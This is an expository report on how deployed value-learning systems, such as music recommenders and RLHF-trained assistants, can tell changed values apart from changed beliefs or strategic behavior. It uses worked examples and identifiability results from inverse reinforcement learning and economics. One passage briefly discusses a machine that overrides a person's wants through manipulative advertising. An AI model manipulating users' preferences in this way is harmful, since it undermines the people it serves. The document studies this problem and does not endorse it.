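# Telling adapted behavior apart from changed values after a value-learning system is deployed

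## What can change when people start acting differently toward a deployed system?

A value learner infers what people want from their behavior or feedback, then acts on that inference. Examples include music and video recommenders, a household robot that watches how its owner stacks the dishes, and an AI assistant trained on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Once such a system is in use, people often start to behave differently toward it. Their beliefs about the world or the system may have changed, they may be trying to steer it, or they may now want different things. The system should respond differently in each case, although the behavior it records can look much the same.

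### How a value learner reads behavior

Value-learning systems learn from several kinds of behavior. People click, skip and finish songs in the ordinary course of using a system, and they give ratings deliberately as feedback. They may also correct something the system has just done, as when someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, or demonstrate a whole task. In each case, the system tries to infer what people want from what they do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find this kind of inference in several branches of machine learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that would make sense of a person's recorded behavior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically does the same with people's comparisons between a model's outputs. Many papers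 on recommenders treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and presume that those are the items people find most rewarding.

Since people do not always pick what they like best, these methods need some assumption about how wants turn into choices. The usual one in machine learning goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, U is how much the person wants the outcome, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. β is how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, the person comes to pick the best option almost every time. A value learner uses the formula in reverse to look for the U that would have made the observed choices likely. For example, the estimated U for folk music is high if a listener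 finishes most of the folk songs an app plays, and it falls if the listener starts skipping them.

A person's choice depends both on what they want, U, and on what they expect to happen, E. The formula describes what the person does only if E is their own expectation. An app that has no record of what a listener expects from the next song will tend to attribute every change in behavior to a change in U.

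### Three reasons to skip a folk song

Suppose a listener used to play folk songs to the end and has begun to skip them, and the app responds by playing fewer.

She may have lost her taste for folk. She knows what the songs are like, has no complaint about the selection, and no longer wants to hear them. In that case the app's response is right, and the remaining task is to find out what she would like instead.

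She may expect the suggestions to be poor. Perhaps the app suggested several dull covers in the spring, and now she skips anything with a banjo before the first verse. She would still enjoy a good folk song. In that case, the app should choose better songs and give her a reason to hear one out, perhaps by starting with a singer she already loves. Suggesting less folk would do harm, because she would have fewer chances to find out that the suggestions have improved.

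Or she may skip a folk song she would like to hear because she fears that playing it will make the app suggest too many more. This happened before, when she played one ballad on a Sunday and the app suggested folk for the rest of the week. The problem is the app's update rule, which should give a single play less weight or let her hear a song without affecting later suggestions. If the app responds to her skips by cutting folk, she avoids the excess but also loses the occasional ballad she wanted, because the app counted each skip as evidence that she dislikes folk.

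The opposite error also does harm, though less. If a listener really has lost the taste for folk music, an app that keeps offering better and better folk songs is a nuisance.

A person's values are how much she wants each possible outcome, regardless of how likely she thinks it is. Formal work represents them as a reward function, the U in the formula above. The first listener's values changed. The second listener had a belief change, meaning a change in what she expects to follow from an action, including how much she will enjoy it. The third is engaged in strategic adaptation, which means she chooses an action partly to influence what the system learns and therefore what it does later. The same puzzle arises outside music, for example when someone turns to a chatbot for emotional support more often each month.

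### Where the explanations run together

Strategic adaptation depends on people's beliefs about how the system responds to them. The listener who fears a flood of suggestions has come to believe that the app reacts strongly to a single play, but her opinion of the songs has not changed. If her choice had no effect on later suggestions, she would have no reason to skip, whereas the listener who expects dull covers would still skip. Skipping to prevent a flood is strategic even if the app would never have sent one.

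People's beliefs can also change without new evidence. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe how long use of chatbots might make people more confident and readier to act without any new information. They distinguish cognitive drift, a gradual shift in beliefs, confidence and ways of reading a situation, from behavioral drift, a shift in what people delegate, check and decide. They suspect that users seldom notice either. The paper offers a framework and a research agenda, so it does not establish how often this happens, but it does show why "belief change" has to cover more than learning something true.

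A harder case is learning that one enjoys something. Imagine a second listener who has never heard folk music, tries a song on a friend's advice, loves it and plays folk every day from then on. We can say equally well that she has found some of the moving music she always wanted or that she has acquired a new want. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), distinguish doxastic preference change, which results from a change of belief, from valuational change, which starts in a person's basic evaluations. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may lose that preference if they stop believing that it does. Someone who grows tired of a favorite mustard has revised an evaluation. The folk listener is harder to classify because it is unclear whether she wants folk for its own sake or as a means to being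 moved by music.

Other changes in behavior fit none of the three explanations. The listener may skip out of habit, before she has recognized the song. Her new commute may be too short for ballads. Or her options may have changed. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out that most models of rational action assume that every possible option is there from the start, while real preferences can shift when unforeseen possibilities come to light. A listener who discovers a genre she had never heard of may play less folk while liking it as much as before. If she found the new genre on a rival service, the app has no record of what drew her away.

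### The case that tastes never change

Some economists have doubted that anyone needs to explain behavior by a change in values. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their view, what looks like a change of taste is a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include skill and information. They argue that people want market goods only as a means to what they call commodities, which each household produces for itself from goods, time and skill.

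Music is one of their own cases. The commodity is music appreciation, and a person produces it from hours of listening and from a stock of skill that past listening and education have built up. More skill makes each hour yield more. The price of a unit of appreciation at time j is then

π_j = w / MP_j − A_j

where w is the wage, standing for the worth of an hour, MP_j is the extra appreciation that one more hour brings, and A_j is the worth of the future hours saved because listening now adds to the skill. As skill accumulates, MP_j rises and the first term falls. A_j shrinks too as the years ahead run out, which pushes the price the other way, but Stigler and Becker take the first effect to dominate, at least among the young. Appreciation gets cheaper, so people consume more of it relative to other things, and their tastes have stayed where they were. Hours of listening need not rise, because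 a practiced listener gets more out of each one. An app that counts hours could therefore register a decline while the person was enjoying more music than ever.

The same argument also applies if the app plays less folk. The listener's ear for it may fade, so that she gets less from each song and turns to something else, even though her taste hasn't changed.

Stigler and Becker give addiction, advertising, habit and fashion the same treatment. Taking heroin uses up a stock of "euphoric capital", so the same euphoria later requires more of the drug. If demand for euphoria falls little enough in response, heroin use grows while euphoria declines. Advertising leads the household to believe, correctly or not, that it gets more from the product. Habit saves people from having to search and decide again. Fashion goods produce social distinction, which shrinks as others catch up. This redescription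 yields predictions. A tax should reduce addicts' consumption a good deal if the addiction is beneficial, like music, but only a little if it is harmful. Older people should adapt less than the young to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years left to recoup the investment in new skills.

In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Stigler and Becker say that their thesis of stable tastes can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its results. They call unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has bogged down. This is a fair warning to anyone who builds value learners, because a designer who can attribute every failed prediction to changed tastes has explained nothing. But assuming fixed tastes carries the same risk. If skill, information and an unobserved commodity can all vary, an analyst can nearly always find some set of prices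 that accounts for the behavior without a change in tastes.

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give four arguments that preferences really do change. Many successful explanations of behavior, from social imitation to parental influence, treat it as preference change. Changes in behavior also accompany bodily changes, such as changes in blood sugar for eating and in hormones for sexual behavior. People notice that they enjoy different things than they did as children. And the idea of self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change, since it involves planning around appetites one expects to have. The argument from successful explanations is the weakest against Stigler and Becker, who would restate those explanations in terms of prices. The bodily evidence is harder to explain this way. They could count a hormone as another input to household production, but a hormone is not information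 about anything, and "price" would then include whatever makes a person want something more.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, criticize the version of the thesis that relies on information alone. In this version, the modeler describes the alternatives so finely that preferences over them never need to change, then treats each apparent change as new information about which alternative a choice will lead to. Dietrich and List accept that this works for some cases, but as a general account it assumes too much about people. A person would have to revise her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Because that rule cannot raise a probability from zero, she must have given some probability in advance to every outcome that would later matter, and could never have been unaware of one. She would also have to be consistent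 over time, so that no plan of hers needed protection from her later self. But people do protect their plans, as when a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of the bar because he can predict how the wine will tempt him once he is inside. Similarly, someone who deletes a music app every Sunday night expects to want another hour of music when she should be asleep, even though she doesn't expect to learn anything about music by Monday.

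In Dietrich and List's own account, preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning which ones move the person at the time. After an attack of gallstones, someone may rank foods by how healthy they are and lose interest in how rich they taste. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) had already distinguished changes of this kind, which experience or a psychological shift can cause, from learning. The person's ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed even through these changes. Dietrich and List and their opponents both explain change by something stable underneath, but they disagree about what it is.

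*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) distinguishes three models by what they allow to change. In the narrowest, only a person's information changes. A wider one also lets her prior beliefs change, and the widest lets her fundamental desires change as well. The widest model seems the sensible one for a value learner's designers to adopt, because it still allows for the cases the narrower ones describe and does not commit them to finding changed desires everywhere. The claim that tastes never change is too strong, but it is still good practice to look for a change in price, skill or information before concluding that values have changed.

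### Preferences that form in the choosing

The listener may not have had a definite taste for folk in the first place, although all of this assumes she did. On the discovery view, a preference exists before anyone asks about it, and choices and questions reveal it. On the construction view, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the situation makes prominent. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of evidence for the construction view. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They favor a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the matching chance of death. The order of questions in a survey also changes their answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference already influences how it forms.

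Choosing tends to make people value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. For example, a listener with no firm view of folk might skip a folk song because she is in a hurry, and afterwards like folk slightly less because it is the sort of thing she skips. But Kanwal and Tran cite later research that attributes much of this effect to learning and inference, as if people were drawing conclusions about themselves from their own behavior. If that is right, part of what looks like a new preference is a new belief about oneself, which raises the case of the convert to folk again.

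Preference construction affects some levels of motivation more than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants from goals, identities and abstract values such as security or benevolence, and the abstract values persist for long periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people build their preferences from more basic reasons and values. On either account, a person can form a new preference between two playlists without any change in what she cares about more deeply.

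### The working definition

In this report, a belief change is a change in what a person expects an action to bring about, whether or not the new expectation is accurate. A change in behavior is strategic adaptation to the extent that it would disappear if her choices had no effect on what the system does later. A value change is a change in how much an outcome matters to her, holding fixed her beliefs about the world and the system and the options available to her.

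The definition is partly a convention. When someone loses a taste, her enjoyment and her expectation of enjoyment both fall, and the definition counts this as a change of value because the expectation only follows the enjoyment. If the listener would have liked folk all along and has just found out, her belief changed. If months of listening have trained her ear, so that a song that would once have bored her now delights her, the definition records a change of value where Stigler and Becker would record a lower price of enjoying music. It departs from them for a practical reason, which is that the app deals with songs and should play her more folk whichever description is correct. A shift in which properties she attends to, of the kind Dietrich and List describe, also counts as a value change for as long as it lasts. How long it must last to matter depends on the system. An app picking the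 next song has to account for an evening's mood, but one that keeps a profile for years does not.

The definition of value change excludes habit and changes in the options on offer, which are rival explanations to rule out. It also doesn't cover what caused a value change or whether the change was good. If the listener had no settled view of folk music before the app began to offer it, her values have formed rather than changed, and the app has no earlier taste to recover.

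## Why can behavior alone not tell the explanations apart?

The definitions of belief change, strategic adaptation and value change depend on things a music app does not record. It logs only the songs it suggested and whether the listener played or skipped them. A small calculation shows how hard it is to tell the three apart from that log.

### One play rate, many explanations

Suppose that P, the listener's chance of playing a suggested folk song, follows this rule:

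log(P / (1 − P)) = m·v + g

The left side is the log-odds of playing the song rather than skipping it, which is zero when she plays half the songs and positive when she plays more. On the right, v is how much she values hearing a good folk song, on a scale where skipping is worth zero, and m is the probability she assigns to the suggested song being good. g is the value she places on how she expects playing the song to affect later suggestions, in the same units as v. It is negative if she fears getting too many folk songs. The rule is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the reliability parameter β set to 1.

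In spring, v is 2, m is 0.5 and g is 0, so the log-odds are 1 and she plays 73% of the folk songs. By autumn she plays 50%, so the log-odds have dropped to 0. Any of the following changes would produce exactly that drop.

| What changed since spring | v | m | g | Log-odds | Play rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spring) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Her values | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Her belief about the suggestions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
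| Her strategy | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Some of each | 1.6 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |

The last row is one of infinitely many mixtures, because every combination in which m·v equals −g gives a play rate of 50%. A longer log would not narrow them down. Ten thousand suggestions would give her play rate to within about one percentage point, but the app would still have to infer v, m and g from that one number. The table also makes the app's task easier by treating the spring values as known. A listener with v = 2, m = 1 and g = −1 would also have played 73% in spring, while steering the app all along.

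An app that ignores m and g attributes the whole change to v. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travelers' preferences from their routes, describes this as a general problem. When a model leaves something out, the reward it learns can also reflect people's beliefs and the constraints on them. This can happen even when the learner knows the facts about the world. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers to see it move left. A learner that knows the grid has edges, and assumes she knows this too, concludes that she attaches a large reward to the left side.

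Marklund and Van Roy propose to score each stretch of movement by the reward along the way plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. They prove that this recovers her goals even when her beliefs are false. They assume that some reward function represents her preferences over whole futures, and that her choices between short stretches match her preferences over the futures she imagines. But their method needs people to compare stretches side by side, and a log of plays and skips contains no such comparisons.

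### More unknowns than observations

The same trouble arises in richer models, where each choice affects later ones. Economists study these as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists study them as inverse reinforcement learning. Both describe a person who moves between states, takes an action in each, receives a reward r, and holds beliefs p about which state will come next. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period counts compared with this one. The person's policy, π, is the chance that she takes each action in each state.

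Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a function of the rest, π = f(γ, r, p), and ask whether anyone can run the function backward. Without further restrictions, nobody can. If choices follow the same kind of formula as the listener's, the log-odds in a state equal the difference between two long-run values:

log(π(play) / π(skip)) = Q(play) − Q(skip), where Q(a) = r(a) + γ · (expected value of the next state after a)

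From her behavior we can infer the difference between the two Qs, but not either Q by itself, or how much of each comes from the reward now and how much from what she expects later. In the running example, g is part of what she expects later. It is γ times the difference in value between the future she expects after playing and the one she expects after skipping, so it combines her beliefs about the app, her feelings about a flood and her patience.

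Suppose there are two states, a normal week and a folk-heavy one, and two actions, play and skip. The app observes only two numbers, her play rate in each kind of week, but it has to determine nine unknowns: four rewards (one for each action in each state), four transition probabilities (her believed chance that a folk-heavy week comes next, after each action in each state) and the discount factor. Adding states widens the gap, because the number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states.

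Because behavior alone can't separate beliefs from rewards, researchers add assumptions. A common one is rational expectations, which holds that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the analyst can estimate p from the data. For the folk listener, this would rule out in advance the possibility that she still expects dull covers from an app that has stopped suggesting them. Occasionally researchers can safely assume the reward is known and estimate the beliefs instead, but this requires an objective measure of reward, which music lacks. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the study could then estimate what servers believed about their own serves.

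Behavior also doesn't show why a person's choices vary. In the economists' model, people always take the best option, but which option is best depends partly on passing preferences that the observer cannot see. In one popular model from machine learning, people gain something from varying their choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models generate identical data when their scales match. A listener who plays half her folk songs may be following her mood each time, or she may simply like variety.

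### Different rewards, same behavior

Suppose now that the app somehow knows the listener's beliefs and her discount factor, and has only the rewards left to find. It still can't find them. Choose any number h for each state, and change the rewards as follows:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

This is reward shaping, which adds a reward for arriving in a state and subtracts the same discounted amount for leaving it one step later. Over any course of action these terms cancel, except for the h of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. Every plan's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the person's behavior doesn't change.

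Shaping can turn a strategic listener into one who has lost her taste for folk songs. Suppose a folk song is worth 1 to her on average, as in spring (m·v = 0.5 × 2). Each play causes a flood in the next period, and each skip prevents one. A flood lowers her reward by 2 while it lasts, whatever she does, and γ is ½. The prospect of a flood then lowers the value of playing by ½ × 2 = 1, which is the g = −1 in the table, and she plays half the songs. Now let h be −2 for a flood and 0 for a normal period.

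| State and action | Her reward | Add ½·h of next state | Subtract h of this state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, play | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, skip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood, play | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Flood, skip | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The shaped rewards describe someone who doesn't care whether she hears folk and doesn't mind floods. She too plays half the songs in both states, as long as the app doesn't change.

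The two listeners behave differently once the app changes. If it stops reacting to single plays, the strategic listener no longer has a reason to hold back and returns to playing 73%, while the indifferent one stays at 50%. More generally, Rawat and Rust state that rewards related by shaping imply the same policy under the original transition probabilities, but not under new ones. A change in beliefs can also separate the explanations. If m rose to 1, meaning the listener in the first table came to trust every suggestion, her play rate would stay at 50% if her values had changed, rise to 73% if she had been acting strategically, and rise to 88% if she had only lost faith in the suggestions. An app that uses the wrong explanation can fit past behavior perfectly and still mispredict the effect of its next update.

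The usual way to force a single answer is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, often at zero. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) explains that applied researchers do this because choice probabilities alone cannot determine the payoffs, and warns that the assumption is not innocuous. In this example, it fails if the app uses skipping as the anchor, which is a natural choice because doing without a song seems to be worth nothing. For the strategic listener, a skip during a flood has a reward of −2. If the app sets that reward to zero, the only remaining rewards that fit her behavior are the four zeros, so the app wrongly concludes that she stopped liking folk.

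### Any reward can fit any behavior

All of this assumes that people pursue their rewards fairly well, but real people forget, procrastinate and misjudge. If the app has to learn both how someone plans and what she wants, any set of wants can fit her behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this with what they call a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner represents all of a person's rationality and biases. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Their proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner describes a listener who would skip the same songs no matter what she wanted, so her skipping is compatible with loving folk, hating it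 or having any other preference.

If a machine makes no assumption about the planner, any policy it adopts could make the person forgo at least half as much reward as the worst policy would under the worst possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using an earlier result about corrupted rewards.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out such a planner, however implausible it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must yield the observed policy when its planner is applied to its reward, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs her behavior. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and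 she succeeds. Each adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to record how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, for example that an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, based on the variety of human judgments about rationality and the long failure to find a simple theory of it. Their case against choosing by simplicity does not rest entirely on this conjecture. If both halves of the sensible explanation are reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and plans as badly as possible, the behavior is the same and the program is hardly any longer. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to favor what she wants over its exact opposite. The argument depends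 on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short, but it holds in any language in which the basic steps are easy to write.

People nevertheless guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Most onlookers would say that she wants the money, and they would usually be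 right, because they already know something about poker players.

The theorem therefore still allows inference from behavior, but anyone who claims that a listener's values have changed has to state an assumption about how she plans and defend it on grounds other than how well it fits her behavior.

### When the change happened

When behavior shifts over time, it is natural to assume that people's values seldom change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this assumption. They first show that infinitely many sequences of changing rewards fit any record of changing behavior, because once rewards can change, shaping can be applied anew at every step. They then select the sequence with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record, extending one constant reward over as long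 a period as it can explain and starting a new one where it fails. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches.

In tests on simulated agents moving around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps, with rewards that switched five times, the algorithm found all five switches when it had either the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. With less data, the method leans toward inferring that rewards stayed the same, so it would tend to miss real changes in a listener's values, because every listener's record is short.

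A larger difficulty is that the method depends on assumptions the analyst brings to the data. One is a preference for few switches, which Shehab and colleagues call Occam's razor and which is a reasonable prior. Their agents' rewards really did switch, and the algorithm knew how the grid worked, so it could report only reward switches. Applied to the folk listener in the same way, it would report one switch in her values around the time she began to skip. But one switch in her beliefs about the suggestions, or one in her strategy, fits just as well, so a preference for fewer switches can't decide among the three. If the rule counted only switches in values and let beliefs vary freely, it would find none, and every listener would appear to have the stable tastes that Stigler and Becker recommended assuming.

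Sometimes behavior reverses although nothing on the list has changed. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who joins a gym and then doesn't exercise. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits have a reward of 30, each one step after the last. She gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting and fits human choices better than a constant discount factor does. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so she goes home. Her rewards and beliefs are the same throughout, and she isn't trying to influence anyone. An observer who assumed constant discounting could easily conclude that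 she had changed her mind about exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to work out even which course of action would be best by their own rewards.

The ambiguity is most troublesome when the system itself may have caused the change. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who acts one way when left alone and another way after a machine has influenced her, through manipulative advertising or something more extreme. Her behavior fits both the explanation that she is rational throughout and has acquired new wants, and the explanation that her wants are unchanged but the machine has overridden her ability to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting a machine's action as an override when it leads her to behave in ways that serve her reward function badly. This definition is sensible, but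 applying it requires already knowing her reward function, and her new behavior is equally good evidence for two different ones.

### Predictions on which every explanation agrees

An analyst who wants to forecast behavior may not need to know which explanation is true, as long as all the explanations that fit the observed behavior give the same forecast. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, the economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show when this is the case. The forecasts agree when a policy adds an amount fixed in advance to the reward for an action, and generally when it removes an option. Except in special cases, they differ when the policy changes the transition probabilities, changes rewards by a percentage, or gives one group the rewards of another.

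The first table shows why we can't tell the explanations apart from behavior alone. Suppose the app offers the listener a single bonus, worth exactly 1 to her, for playing the next folk song. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1 in every autumn row, so the play rate is 73% under every explanation. We can't calculate the effect of a promise to double her enjoyment of good folk songs in the same way, because we don't know how much she enjoys them.

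Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this matters with data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero because it had no better values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected those zeros after using land resale prices as extra evidence. The old and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer, and in some cases those responses went in opposite directions.

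The reply has limits for a value learner. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and can infer people's beliefs from the data, so their result addresses only ambiguity about rewards. These assumptions don't matter for a single bonus, but they do for a permanent one, because the listener would also look forward to later bonuses, and how much she did so would depend on what she believed her choices would lead to. The result also concerns one person in a fixed environment. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that when several parties respond to one another, explanations that fit the same behavior can give different predictions even for additive changes. An app that revises its update rule as the listener's behavior changes is closer to that situation than to a farmer's field.

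The explanations predict different results for the app's most useful remedies, better songs and a gentler update rule, because both remedies change the consequences of playing a song. An analyst who can't make a single forecast can sometimes still obtain a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for computing such a range and for narrowing it with mild assumptions.

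Predicting what people will do is easier than judging whether they benefit. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that in standard models of demand, market shares are the same whichever normalization the analyst picks, but levels of welfare generally are not. An app that dropped folk music might correctly predict what the listener would play instead, but that prediction wouldn't show whether she missed folk.

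## Does watching people longer, or in more situations, help?

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more observations in the same environment cannot separate rewards that differ only by shaping. Changing the environment can reveal the difference. For example, when the app stops reacting to single plays, only the strategic listener returns to folk. Several research groups have proved theorems that formalize this observation.

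### Two environments, one reward

The central result comes from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They begin by counting what is missing. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n·k numbers. The person's choice probabilities supply only n·(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state, and Cao and colleagues show that these are the long-run values V(s) of being in each state. Any choice of V gives a reward that fits the behavior:

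r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · (expected V of the next state after a)

Suppose the same person, with the same rewards, also acts in a second environment where actions have different consequences. Her behavior there gives a second equation of this kind, with the same r on the left but a new π, a new V and new transition probabilities. Setting the two right-hand sides equal removes r and leaves n·k linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward except for a constant added to every entry, which never affects a choice. A difference in how heavily people discount the future can replace the difference in consequences.

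*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. The test puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. Two environments usually pass. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

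Suppose that before the folk listener had the app, she used an internet radio station that let her skip songs and ran folk-heavy weeks at random half the time, whatever she did. On the app, a play brings on a folk-heavy week and a skip prevents one. Two states and two actions give four equations with rank 3, so the pair passes the test. She played 73% of folk songs on the radio, which is log-odds of 1, and plays 50% on the app, which is log-odds of 0. Only the effect of her choices on later weeks differs, so the drop of 1 must be the discounted loss from a folk-heavy week. With γ at ½, the loss itself is 2, which matches the strategic listener's reward.

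In practice, the method needs a large contrast between environments. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated behavior become large errors in the reward. If a play raised the chance of a flood by only 5 percentage points, the analyst would multiply the change in log-odds by 40 to get the cost of a flood. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds would become an error of 4 in the cost, twice the true value.

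Some rewards can't be identified from behavior, however many environments people are observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the situation includes a variable that develops on its own, such as the weather. The listener can't make it rain, so a bonus for rainy weeks would never change what she plays. The data can still be enough for prediction. In their simulation of a grid with wind, data from four wind patterns did not identify the reward but were enough to work out the best behavior under a new pattern.

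If variety helps, an experimenter can choose it deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few. When only certain environments are available, always picking the most revealing one next works nearly as well as possible. Villin and colleagues add guarantees about how much data this takes. Their method tries every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those that would reveal most about the parts still in doubt. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They have in mind a robotics lab, where it is easier to change an object's friction than to get more of a skilled operator's time. An app's developers can also change its rules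 easily, though users would notice.

### What the proofs hold fixed

All of these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment "(but with fixed reward)" could take the place of several people. This is a mild assumption for a robot arm in a lab. But if the two environments are life before and after the app, it means assuming that the app did not change what the listener wants, which is what we are trying to find out.

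Suppose three listeners behave identically, first with the radio and then with the app, but for different reasons. The last column shows what each would do if the app stopped reacting to single plays.

| What happened after the app arrived | On the radio | On the app | App no longer reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values are the same, and she skips to prevent floods | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| She lost her taste for folk and doesn't mind floods | 73% | 50% | 50% |
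| She came to expect dull covers and doesn't mind floods | 73% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who applies the theorem to the first two columns concludes that all three listeners have a fondness for folk and a flood cost of 2. This answer is correct for the first listener but wrong, though precise, for the other two. The remedy it implies, a gentler update rule, would not help those two.

Cao and colleagues' theorem offers some protection, because a reward that fits both environments either does not exist or is unique up to a constant. The example has four equations of rank 3, so one is left over as a check. It requires the log-odds to fall by the same amount in normal weeks as in folk-heavy ones. If the listener had tired of folk only in the folk-heavy weeks, her play rate would have dropped in those weeks alone, no single reward would fit, and the analyst would know that an assumption had failed.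 But the check wouldn't show which one. It might be the assumption that her reward was fixed, or the assumption that she knew how the app worked. The check also can't detect a taste that fades equally in both kinds of week, as in the table.

The natural fix is to apply the theorem twice. The analyst would observe the listener in two environments before the app arrives to find her old reward, and in two environments afterward to find her new one, then compare them. Her reward would have to stay fixed only within each period, which is much more plausible over two weeks than over a year. The difficulty is mostly practical, since few companies vary people's circumstances before launching a product, and the earlier observations can't be collected after launch.

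The comparison also depends on how reliably she chooses in each period. Only the product of the reward and the reliability parameter β can be inferred from behavior, and Cao and colleagues assume β is known. If she became half as careful about what she skipped but the estimate used the same β, every difference in her estimated reward would halve, as though she cared half as much about everything. The repair also doesn't account for beliefs. The theorem assumes that each person knows the consequences of her actions, but people seldom know what their actions will do in an app they have just installed.

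### People who are still learning

People facing a new system change their behavior as they learn how it works and what they enjoy. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied what happens when an observer ignores this and assumes that the person's way of acting is fixed. They used simulated people so that they knew the true rewards. Each simulated person kept a running estimate of how good each action was in each state, revised it after every attempt, and chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

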